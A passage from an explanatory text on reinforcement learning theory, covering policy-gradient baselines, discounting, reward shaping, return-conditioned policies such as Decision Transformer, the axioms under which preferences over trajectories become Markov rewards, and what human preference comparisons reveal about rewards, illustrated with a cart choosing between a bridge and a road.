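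The algorithm can solve this problem by subtracting a baseline b(s_t) from the reward-to-go. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. The score has an average of zero, so the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same identity removes past rewards. In the example, the state at the second step has to record which reward came first, so a baseline equal to the state's value cancels the 10 or −10 exactly.

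Baselines also help when all returns are positive. Without one, the update pushes up the probability of every action the agent tries, including the poor ones. Subtracting the average return gives below-average episodes a negative weight.

The table shows what each kind of episode contributes to the cart's estimate when the cart chooses its action at Dock by tossing a fair coin. The baseline is 4.2, the value of Dock under that policy. The last two rows use the averaged reward of 4 for every crossing.

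| Weight on the score | Road | Safe crossing | Failed crossing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original return | 2.2 | −5 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Original return − 4.2 | 0.1 | −2.9 | 12.1 | 4.2 |
| Averaged return | 2.2 | −2 | −2 | 2.1 |
| Averaged return − 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Every row has an average of 0.1, so all four weights give the same expected gradient. The baseline alone doesn't help much here, because most of the noise comes from luck on the bridge. Averaging over next states removes that luck. If we also subtract the baseline, a single episode gives the exact gradient.

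A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't average the reward this way, but it can estimate Q(s,a). OpenAI's *Proof for Using Q-Function in Policy Gradient Formula* shows that Q can replace the reward-to-go, because Q is the expected reward-to-go given the state and action. Subtracting the state's value from Q gives the advantage. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) states that weighting by the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. But the learner has to estimate the advantage, and a poor estimate can bias the gradient.

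### The missing discount

The sum that remains for step t is γ^t r_t + γ^(t+1) r_{t+1} + …, which equals γ^t G_t. The exact gradient of the expected discounted return therefore weights the score by γ^t G_t, but most algorithms use G_t alone. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. None included the outer γ^t, and only one of the eight papers pointed out the omission.

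Nota and Thomas proved that without this factor, the expected update may not be the gradient of any objective. It can lead to the worst possible policy. In one of their examples, an agent chooses twice between actions A and B and has to use the same probabilities both times. On the first choice, A gives 1 and B gives −1. On the second, A gives −2 and then 100, while B gives 2 and then −100. With γ = 0, only the first reward of the episode counts, so following the exact gradient makes A more likely. Without the outer factor, the second choice counts as much as the first. B's immediate reward is 4 higher there, which outweighs A's advantage of 2 on the first choice. The agent therefore learns to choose B every time, which gives the lowest possible discounted return (−1) and the lowest possible undiscounted return (−99).

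The example uses γ = 0 to keep the arithmetic simple, but Nota and Thomas say that similar ones exist for γ = 0.99 or higher in long tasks. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) shows, however, that under some conditions on the policy, the error in the gradient's direction is at most of order 1 − γ, so it shrinks as γ approaches 1. Schulman and colleagues avoid the question by choosing an undiscounted objective, for which the outer factor is 1. They use γ inside the reward-to-go only to reduce noise, and accept that this biases the gradient by giving less weight to delayed effects.

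### Which reward belongs to which action

The reward-to-go G_t has to start with r_t, the reward for the transition that follows a_t. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* labels this reward R_{t+1}, and someone who mixes the two conventions can easily start the sum one reward too late. With γ = 0.8, the correct reward-to-go is 4 for the bridge and 3.8 for the road. Starting late gives the bridge 0, because its only reward comes with the crossing, and gives the road 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the cart would learn to take the road. The opposite mistake, starting one reward too early, doesn't bias the gradient, because it only adds a past reward.

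If the agent collects state rewards on leaving a state, the reward for step t is R(s_t). The agent gets this reward whatever it does next, so, like the earlier payment of 100, it adds noise but no information about the action and can be left out of the sum. Schulman and colleagues prove more generally that an algorithm can subtract any quantity that is already settled when the agent chooses a_t. If the agent collects state rewards on entering a state, however, the reward for step t is R(s_{t+1}), which can depend on the action and so has to stay in the sum.

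### Shaping as a baseline

Potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, does change the reward-to-go. The extra rewards from step t onward cancel in the same way as those for a whole trajectory, and only the first potential remains. If terminal states have a potential of 0,

G'_t = G_t − Φ(s_t)

The agent is already in s_t when it chooses a_t, so Φ(s_t) acts as a baseline. Shaping therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged but can raise or lower the variance of gradient estimates. If the potential is the value function, the shaped reward-to-go is the original reward-to-go minus the usual baseline.

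On the road, a potential of 6 for Road has the following effect.

| Reward | Dock to Road | Road to Goal | Reward-to-go at Dock | Reward-to-go at Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 6 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Shaped | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |

The return is 4.4 under both rewards, but the reward-to-go at Road falls from 6 under the original reward to 0 under the shaped one. Reward-to-go is therefore not a fixed property of a task.

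Shaping is equivalent to a baseline only if the algorithm sums the shaped rewards with the original discount factor γ. Schulman and colleagues shape the reward with an estimated value function V but discount the shaped rewards more steeply, by γλ, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ = 1, the sum is G_t − V(s_t), and errors in V don't bias the gradient. If λ = 0, only the first shaped reward counts, which reduces the noise but relies on V being accurate.

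Suppose the cart correctly estimates Dock's value at 4.2 but underestimates Road's at 3. The shaped rewards on the road are then −1 + 0.9 × 3 − 4.2 = −2.5 and 6 − 3 = 3. With λ = 1, they add up to −2.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.2, which is the road's true advantage. With λ = 0, the estimated advantage is −2.5, so the cart would learn to avoid the road.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, apply the equivalence to language models. They start with a model trained to imitate example answers and use the logarithm of the probability it gives each token as a reward. Under their assumptions, this reward equals an underlying task reward plus a shaping term from a value function. REINFORCE would therefore have the same expected gradient with either reward, so they don't need to estimate the value function. But log-probabilities are never positive, so in practice this reward favours short answers.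 Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through training.

### Policies that aim for a target reward-to-go

A change of baseline averages out in a policy gradient, but it matters more when the policy takes the reward-to-go as an input. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on recorded trajectories. The network learned to predict the action at each step from the reward-to-go, the state and the recent history. To use the trained network, the user enters a target return. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received and uses the remainder as the new target.

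On simulated walking and running tasks, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for a leading value-based method. In a small shortest-path test on a graph, it was trained only on random walks but produced optimal paths when asked for the highest possible return.

Chen and colleagues didn't discount rewards. With a discount, the program also has to divide the remainder by γ. If a cart starts with a target of 4.4 and takes the road, its new target is (4.4 + 1)/0.9 = 6 under the original reward and (4.4 − 4.4)/0.9 = 0 under the shaped reward. The training data for the original reward never include a target of 0 at Road, so nobody can predict from them what the policy would do with that target if Road had more than one action. If Dock also had a potential of 4.4, even the first target would have to change, from 4.4 to 0.

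In principle, users can simply subtract Φ(s) from the target in each state to convert it. But they don't always choose targets this carefully. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), they usually start with a target above the highest theoretically possible return. This target depends on the scale and form of the reward, and the network has to extrapolate to reach it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, found that the network needs only the latest target. The differences between successive targets are past rewards, which don't help to choose the next action if the observations and actions already contain all the relevant information. Their simpler network, which leaves out the earlier targets, did better than the original.

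### When a high return was luck

A more serious problem arises when outcomes are random. Suppose a fair coin toss at Dock decided whether each recorded cart took the bridge or the road. Every cart with a return of 10 took the bridge, so a policy with a target of 10 always takes the bridge and gets an average return of only 4. A target of 4.4 would lead it to take the road, but the user would have to know that 4.4 is the best achievable average. Rawat explains that a high target favours actions with a good chance of a very high return, which is a different objective from maximising the average return.

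Paster, McIlraith and Ba showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that more data doesn't solve this. In their gambling example, one action always gives 1, while another sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A policy with a target of 1 takes the gamble a third of the time, because a third of the trajectories that returned 1 in the data came from the gamble. Its average return is −0.17.

Sometimes no target return produces an optimal policy. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions whose returns are always 0 or 1. Suppose the good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while the bad one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each then accounts for half of the successes, so a policy with a target of 1 chooses between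 them at random and succeeds half of the time. A target of 0 gives a worse policy. The paper also proves that the approach can find an optimal policy if the dynamics are deterministic, the data include the target return, and the target is the optimal value.

For these policies, however, successor redistribution can change which action they take. If we replace the bridge's rewards of 10 and −20 with their average of 4, the highest return in the data becomes 4.4, and a policy that aims for it takes the road. If we replace them with 5 and 0, the highest return is 5, and the policy takes the bridge again.

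Averaging each step's reward works for the cart because all the randomness is in a single reward. It wouldn't help if the randomness were in which state came next and the rewards followed later. Paster and colleagues therefore average over whole trajectories. Their method groups the trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group doesn't help predict the random outcomes, then uses the group's average return as the target. In the table, 1 is the highest possible expected return.

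| Task | Target from single returns | Target from group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) questioned whether these policies are worth using even on the tasks that suit them. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, they discarded low-return trajectories and trained a simple network to copy the actions in the rest. This did as well as Decision Transformer or better in tasks with sparse rewards, where Decision Transformer was supposed to have an advantage. Copying the best trajectories needs no target, but which ones are kept still depends on luck.

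The remaining attraction is control, since one network could in theory produce a range of behaviour on request. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports large gaps between the returns requested from several such models and the returns obtained. In one running task, the models hardly responded to the target. Yang and Zhang added a penalty that applies whenever a higher target leads the network to an action with a lower estimated Q-value, and the returns then followed the targets much more closely. The penalty compares two actions in the same state, so shaping the reward wouldn't change which action should rank higher, though the user would still have to convert the targets to account for the shaping.

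## Can every preference over trajectories be written as a reward per step?

Not every preference over trajectories can be written as a reward per step. If the preferences are coherent, each trajectory has a single score. We can always split that score into rewards for the steps, as long as each reward may depend on everything that happened before. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, action and next state, exists only if the preferences meet a further condition.

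### A score for whole trajectories

The score comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem has four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which give particular outcomes with particular probabilities. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) applies the theorem to lotteries whose outcomes are trajectories.

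- Completeness: the owner can compare any two lotteries, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: an owner who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an owner who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.

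An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

Suppose the owner's preferences match the original returns. We can give the safe crossing a utility of 1 and the trip into the ditch a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some probability of success at which trying the bridge is as good as taking the road. That probability is 24.4/30, or about 0.813, and it is the road's utility. The real bridge holds with probability 0.8, which is slightly lower, so the owner prefers the road. Multiplying the utilities by 30 and subtracting 20 gives back the returns of 10, 4.4 and −20. From a ranking of the three trajectories alone, we could have learned only that the road's utility is between 0 and 1.

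Some reasonable-sounding preferences break these axioms. Suppose the bridge holds 85% of the time, which makes its expected return 5.5, and the owner wants the highest expected return with at most a 10% chance of the ditch. The owner then prefers the road to the bridge, because the bridge has a 15% chance of the ditch. But a coin toss between the two has only a 7.5% chance of the ditch and an expected return of 4.95, so the owner prefers the toss to the road. This breaks independence, which requires an owner who prefers the road to the bridge to also prefer the road to a coin toss between them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example for constrained MDPs, where the agent maximizes one expected total subject to a limit on another.

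An owner who puts avoiding the ditch ahead of everything else has preferences that violate continuity. The owner prefers the bridge to the road only if the bridge carries no risk of the ditch, so no level of risk makes the two equally good. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework for such lexicographic preferences, which rank one aim strictly above another. A large enough penalty for the ditch would still give the right choice on any particular bridge, but no finite penalty works for every level of risk.

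### Splitting the score into steps

Once there is a utility for trajectories, a reward for each step follows easily. Let h be the history up to now and t the next transition, and write h·t for the history with t added. Bowling and colleagues define the reward as the change in utility:

r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of the empty one, because everything in between cancels.

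Suppose the cart goes from Dock to a second stop, Quay, and then to Goal. It can take a bridge or a road on each leg, and both are now perfectly safe. The owner wants it to use one bridge and one road, in either order, so that thieves can't predict its route. A trip that uses both has a utility of 1, and every other trip or part of a trip has a utility of 0. The first leg then has a reward of 0, and the second has a reward of 1 if the cart switches between bridge and road and 0 if it doesn't.

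The reward at Quay depends on how the cart got there. A Markov reward can't include this, because the state is Quay either way.

### What a Markov reward requires

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first consider an axiom called memorylessness. If two lotteries over what happens next start from the same state, the owner must rank them the same way whatever happened before. At Quay, the owner who wants different routes prefers the road after a bridge and the bridge after a road, which breaks this axiom. An owner who needs a total of at least 5 also breaks it, because the best choice depends on how much the cart has already earned.

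Memorylessness still doesn't guarantee an ordinary reward. Together with the first four axioms, it is equivalent to a utility of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h)

where the transition t now comes first and h is what follows. Each transition has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), which scales everything after it. In an ordinary discounted MDP, every multiplier is γ.

Suppose crossing the bridge from Dock spoils half the cart's load. At Quay, a full load sells for 10 at a market or 6 at a warehouse, and half a load sells for half as much. The market pays more whichever route the cart took, so memorylessness holds. But it pays 4 more after the road and only 2 more after the bridge, so the road has a multiplier of 1 and the bridge has a multiplier of 0.5.

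Additivity, the stronger axiom, rules this out. Take two histories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, two lotteries L and M that start there, any other lotteries N and K, and a probability p. With ≽ for "at least as good as", additivity requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

holds exactly when the same statement holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. In effect, the past must not affect how much better one continuation is than another. It follows that the owner should be indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives either a full load sold to the market or half a load sold to the warehouse, and averages (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. The other swaps the buyers and averages (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5. This owner prefers the first toss, so additivity fails.

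With additivity, every multiplier can be 1, so the utility of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. This excludes ordinary discounting, which makes a difference in rewards matter less after a longer history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh handle discounting by changing the dynamics to add an extra chance of ending at each step.

Bowling and colleagues keep the discount in the preferences. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires every transition t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the owner is indifferent between

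- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

For the load that spoils, let t be the bridge, A the market and B the warehouse, with γ(t) = 0.5. The first lottery is worth 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 6 = 5.33, and the second is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10 = 5.33, so the axiom holds. It fails for the owner who wants different routes. The difference in value between the two routes at Quay would have to be positive after a bridge and negative after a road, but a multiplier of zero or more can't reverse its sign.

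If B is the empty history, whose utility is 0, the axiom becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of t alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that their five axioms hold exactly when such a reward and discount exist, and they checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The reward is then unique up to scale, because the owner has compared fragments of every length, not only complete trips.

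| Axiom added to the first four | Multiplier on what follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Any positive number | A stop that doubles the load |
| Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1 | A bridge that spoils half the load |
| Additivity | Exactly 1 | A plain sum of payments |

Under an even stronger axiom, only the first and last states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that the utility of a trajectory from s to s' is then Φ(s') − Φ(s), as in potential shaping without a discount. Here the potential of the last state isn't fixed at 0, so it can affect the choice. They give chess as an example of a task where only the result counts, and gymnastics as one where the whole performance counts.

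### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study the related question of whether a designer, Alice, can use a reward function to convey a task to an agent, Bob. Alice can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. She may then use any deterministic state, action or transition reward, but not one that depends on history. The environment and discount factor are fixed.

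Each kind of task includes cases that no such reward can express. The paper's main example has two states with two actions each, and the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. The cart's two-leg trip has the same structure. Let the rewards at Dock be x for the bridge and y for the road, and those at Quay be v and w.

| At Dock | At Quay | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
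| Bridge | Road | Yes | x + γw |
| Road | Bridge | Yes | y + γv |
| Bridge | Bridge | No | x + γv |
| Road | Road | No | y + γw |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to x + y + γ(v + w), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than both of the others. Transition rewards don't help, because both routes on a leg lead to the same place. State rewards make all four policies tie.

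The designer could still reward the bridge at Dock and the road at Quay. The cart would behave acceptably, but the reward would treat the opposite order as a mistake. If the bridge at Dock were closed one day, the cart would take the road there and again at Quay.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a reward can rank a whole set of acceptable policies above every other policy only if any acceptable policy can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. This is because an agent can always reach an optimal policy through single-state changes that never make its policy worse. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails this test. Its four acceptable policies differ in every square, so changing the action in one square makes any of them unacceptable.

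In another of their examples, a designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, but this is less troubling because they produce exactly the same trajectories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring preferences over policies to follow from preferences over what happens.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by sampling 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, the share of sets that a reward could express was below 100%. This share fell as the sets grew and as the policies within a set differed more, although the researchers caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

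The share was higher when acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest than when they also had to be equally good. For example, suppose the cart's owner accepts any trip with at least one bridge. A reward of 1 for each bridge gives the three acceptable policies higher values than the fourth. But if those three have equal values, the sums above force the fourth to have the same value.

A designer can check in polynomial time whether a reward exists that expresses a given task. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action there. The task therefore becomes a set of linear inequalities in the rewards, which an algorithm can solve or show to have no solution. This relies on allowing any real number as a reward. Abel and colleagues show that a version of the problem with only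 finitely many possible rewards is NP-hard.

### Rewarding a single policy

Making one deterministic policy optimal is much easier than representing every preference over trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a reward of 1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. If the process never ends, a reward of 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other also works. Always following the policy then gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), and each departure at step t lowers the return by γ^t.

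If episodes end, rewarding each action that matches the desired policy can give a different policy a higher return. Suppose the desired policy is to take the original bridge from Dock, and the road takes three steps instead of two. The bridge gives a return of 1. The road gives 0 for the first step, which departs from the policy, and then 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for correctly continuing along it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) avoids this by giving 0 for actions the desired policy might take and −1 for all others, so no trajectory can have a return above 0. If the desired policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. If it chooses between actions at random, it is still optimal, but so is every policy that always chooses one of those actions.

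A state reward can't express every preference over trajectories. Suppose a guard patrols between two posts and can stay or move at each step, and we want always moving to be the only optimal policy. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) states that a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when its action is optimal in every state, so at both posts, moving must be better than staying. With a state reward, moving is better at the first post only if the second has a higher value, and better at the second only if the first has a higher value. These conditions can't both hold. An action reward can express this preference by rewarding the guard for moving.

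The limit is even clearer if we rank all four deterministic policies in this world: patrolling, staying put, going to the first post and staying there, and going to the second and staying there. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* finds that, with γ = 0.5 and an equal chance of starting at either post, action rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings. State rewards can't produce any, because patrolling and staying put always tie. If each step that starts at the first post earns x and each step that starts at the second earns y, both policies have an expected return of x + y.

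Abel and colleagues give an example where the form of the reward matters across environments. The desired actions are the same in two environments but have opposite effects. In one, they lead the agent to the first of two states and keep it there, while in the other they lead it to the second. A state reward can express the task in either environment but not in both, because it would have to reward each state more than the other. An action reward of 1 for each desired action works in both.

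The claim that any behaviour can be read as reward maximisation is true for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, if action rewards are allowed. But it is nearly trivial, because the reward can be a copy of the policy, and an equally simple reward exists for the opposite behaviour. Observing the policy therefore can't confirm that the agent has a goal in any richer sense. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals as behaviour leaves intelligence with little role beyond carrying out the policy.

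The claim is less trivial if the reward must take a narrower form or rank more than one policy. It is false for the patrolling guard if the reward depends only on the state. It is also false for some behaviour that depends on the past. Suppose a cart shuttles between Dock and Goal and takes a different route from Dock each time. No Markov reward on those states makes this the only optimal behaviour, because there is always an equally good policy that ignores the past.

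Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating a reward as notation whose meaning is a preference between policies. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and two reward functions can mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way. By this standard, a reward that copies a policy may identify the right behaviour but misrepresent the owner's preferences about all other behaviour.

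### Adding memory

The usual remedy is to put the missing history into the state. For the owner who wants different routes, we can split Quay into "Quay after the bridge" and "Quay after the road". An action reward then gives 1 for taking the road in the first state and 1 for taking the bridge in the second. Both acceptable trips have the same return, and if the bridge at Dock is closed, the cart's best action at Quay is to take the bridge. But the cart has to observe the new state. If the owner kept the record privately and gave the cart only the reward, Quay would look the same to the cart after either route.

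In principle, any utility over finite trajectories can be written as a reward per step, because the state can contain the whole history. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. A journey of 20 legs with two routes on each has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories. An agent that treats each history as a separate state learns nothing about one from its experience of another. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute them.

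Far fewer extra states are needed if a short summary of the history is enough. If an owner only wants each route to differ from the one before, the state needs one extra bit, which at most doubles the number of states. A reward machine keeps such a summary systematically. It has a finite number of internal states that change as the agent moves, and the reward can depend on those changes. With 100 states in the MDP and 5 in the machine, the agent has at most 500 combinations to consider. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which preferences that depend on history still obey a recursion, and uses that recursion as the basis for reducing the state.

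Adding history to the state can't make a preference expressible as a reward if the preference breaks one of the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the objective is the average total minus a large enough multiple of the variance of the total, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to a violation of their temporal axiom and suggest enlarging the state, which does let a reward make this policy optimal. But the objective also breaks independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, yet a fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. No utility over trajectories can represent that preference.

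*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards and arbitrary utilities over trajectories. In the paper's comparison, one way is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may be random but depend only on the current state.

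"On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning" found no way of specifying an objective that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. Each of the five objectives in the table below can express a task that the other four can't.

| Objective | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected return, with rewards that depend on a finite memory |
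| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a logical statement about the trajectory is true |
| Limit average reward | The long-run average reward per step |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected return minus a penalty based on the policy's action probabilities |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | A function of the expected return |

An owner who cares about the order of events might choose a reward machine or temporal logic, for example to require that the cart reach Goal without ever entering Ditch. One who wants the cart to be unpredictable could use regularisation, which can make choosing between the routes by coin toss strictly better than always taking either one. Subramani and colleagues point out that many methods for learning rewards from people assume a Markov reward. Such a method will fit a Markov reward even when none can express the owner's preferences.

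## What do comparisons of trajectories reveal about the reward for each step?

Comparisons of trajectories can reveal which policy is best without revealing the reward for each step. How much they reveal depends on whether people compare complete trajectories or fragments, how long the fragments are, and how people's choices relate to the reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person repeatedly watches two clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program then looks for a reward function that makes those choices likely. Christiano and colleagues popularised this method in 2017, and the developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT have used versions of it. It usually relies on the assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Skalse and colleagues make the same assumption, but with later rewards discounted, and work out what an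 unlimited amount of each kind of data would reveal.

### Complete trajectories

Suppose an observer knows the exact return of every complete trip from Dock: 10 for a safe crossing, −20 for a failed one and 4.4 for the road. Each crossing is a single step, so its return is its reward. The road has two steps with rewards x and y, and the observer knows only that x + 0.9y = 4.4. The true rewards, −1 and 6, satisfy this equation, but so do 4.4 and 0, or −10 and 16. These pairs differ by potential shaping, with a different potential on Road for each pair.

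People rarely give exact returns, but they can say which of two trips they prefer. The usual model of their choices allows for mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in return grows:

P(first over second) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

This is a Boltzmann distribution, and β controls how quickly mistakes become rarer. An observer who knows β and sees the same comparison often enough can work out the difference between the two returns from how often each trajectory is chosen. The observer can't work out their level, because all the returns could be lower by some constant k without changing these frequencies. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons between new trajectories and those of a fixed reference policy.

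On transitions the agent can reach, shaping is the only change that these comparisons can't detect. To prove this, suppose that R and R' fit the same comparisons, so that G' = G − k for every complete trajectory. Take any state s that the agent can reach and split a trajectory there. Call the part before s ζ, with n steps, and the rest ξ. The whole return is G(ζ) + γ^n G(ξ) under R, and G'(ζ) + γ^n G'(ξ) under R'. These differ by k, so

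G(ξ) − G'(ξ) = [k − G(ζ) + G'(ζ)]/γ^n

The right-hand side doesn't depend on ξ, so the two returns differ by the same amount for every continuation from s. We call this amount Φ(s).

The difference between the two rewards, R' − R, thus has the same total, −Φ(s), along every continuation from s. As with the additions that are safe under unknown dynamics, this is possible only if

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

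This is potential shaping. In an initial state, the part of the trajectory before s can be empty, so Φ(s) = k. The potential is therefore the same in every initial state, and knowing the exact returns would fix it at 0. In a terminal state, no reward follows under either reward function, so Φ is 0 there. Conversely, any such shaping changes all the returns by the same k, because the added terms telescope.

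Extra starting places reduce the ambiguity. If some carts started at Road, Road would need the same potential as Dock, and k would be the only free number left. But this works only if people compare trips with different starts. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, people compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. If people compared complete trips only with others from the same start, each start could have its own k.

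None of this shaping changes the best policy. The comparisons also rule out successor redistribution, because the returns of the two crossings differ by 30 under the true rewards (10 and −20) but by only 5 under rewards of 5 and 0.

### Fragments of any length

Comparisons of fragments can reveal even more. Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length, including an empty one, which has no steps and a return of 0. If people choose a single step over the empty fragment with probability p, the step's reward is

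R = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

With β = 0.1, people would choose the step from Road to Goal over nothing about 64.6% of the time, which the formula converts to a reward of 6. They would choose a fall into the ditch over nothing about 11.9% of the time, which gives a reward of −20. Only the rewards for impossible transitions, such as Road to Ditch, remain unknown.

This calculation may not be possible with real data, because it requires people to compare a trajectory with an empty one and the observer to know β. Doubling every reward and halving β leads to the same choices, so an observer who doesn't know β can recover the rewards only up to scale.

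### Why mistakes are informative

People's mistakes can reveal how far apart the returns of trajectories are. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 10 in one case, and 0, 9 and 10 in another. An even gamble between the best and the worst trajectory is worth 5, which is better than the middle one in the first case and worse in the second. Someone who never makes a mistake ranks the three trajectories the same way in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart from the ranking. But if people make Boltzmann mistakes with β = 0.2, they choose the best trajectory over the middle one 86% of the time in the first case and 55% of the time in the second.

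The cart example has the same problem. Raising the reward for a safe crossing from 10 to 12 would not change how a perfect judge ranks the fragments, but it would make the bridge worth 5.6, more than the road.

A mistake-free ranking of fragments reveals more about the rewards in some MDPs than in others. Skalse and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio between the rewards. In other MDPs, the ranking reveals only the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are 0.

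Preferences between lotteries supply the missing information even if the owner makes no mistakes. The odds at which the owner is indifferent show where the middle return lies between the other two, as with the road's utility. The table shows what each kind of data leaves undetermined, in addition to the rewards for transitions that the data can't include.

| Unlimited data | What stays open |
|---|---|
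| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential of 0 in every initial state |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every initial state |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same shaping, and the scale of the reward |
| Mistake-free ranking of complete trajectories | At least as much as for lotteries, and more in some MDPs |
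| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing else |
| Mistake-free ranking of fragments of any length | The scale, and much more in some MDPs |

Noisy comparisons are so informative because the model specifies exactly how the probability of a mistake depends on the difference in return. If people instead chose the worse trajectory 10% of the time, however large the difference, the frequencies would reveal only the ranking. Even if the model is right, large differences are hard to measure because mistakes are rare. With β = 1 and a difference of 10, people choose the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons.

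### Fragments of equal length

People often compare only fragments of the same length. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step then raises the sum for an n-step fragment by nc, or by c(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) with discounting. Both fragments in a pair gain the same amount, so the probability of each choice doesn't change, and c can't be determined from any number of such comparisons.

The constant can still change the best policy if episodes differ in length. Subtracting 1 from each of the cart's rewards makes the bridge better than the road. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives a more extreme example, in which an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 per step, and its best policy is never to reach the goal. Both rewards fit the comparisons equally well, so which one a program learns is arbitrary.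 The researchers found that the usual method performed extremely poorly in such tasks without a workaround.

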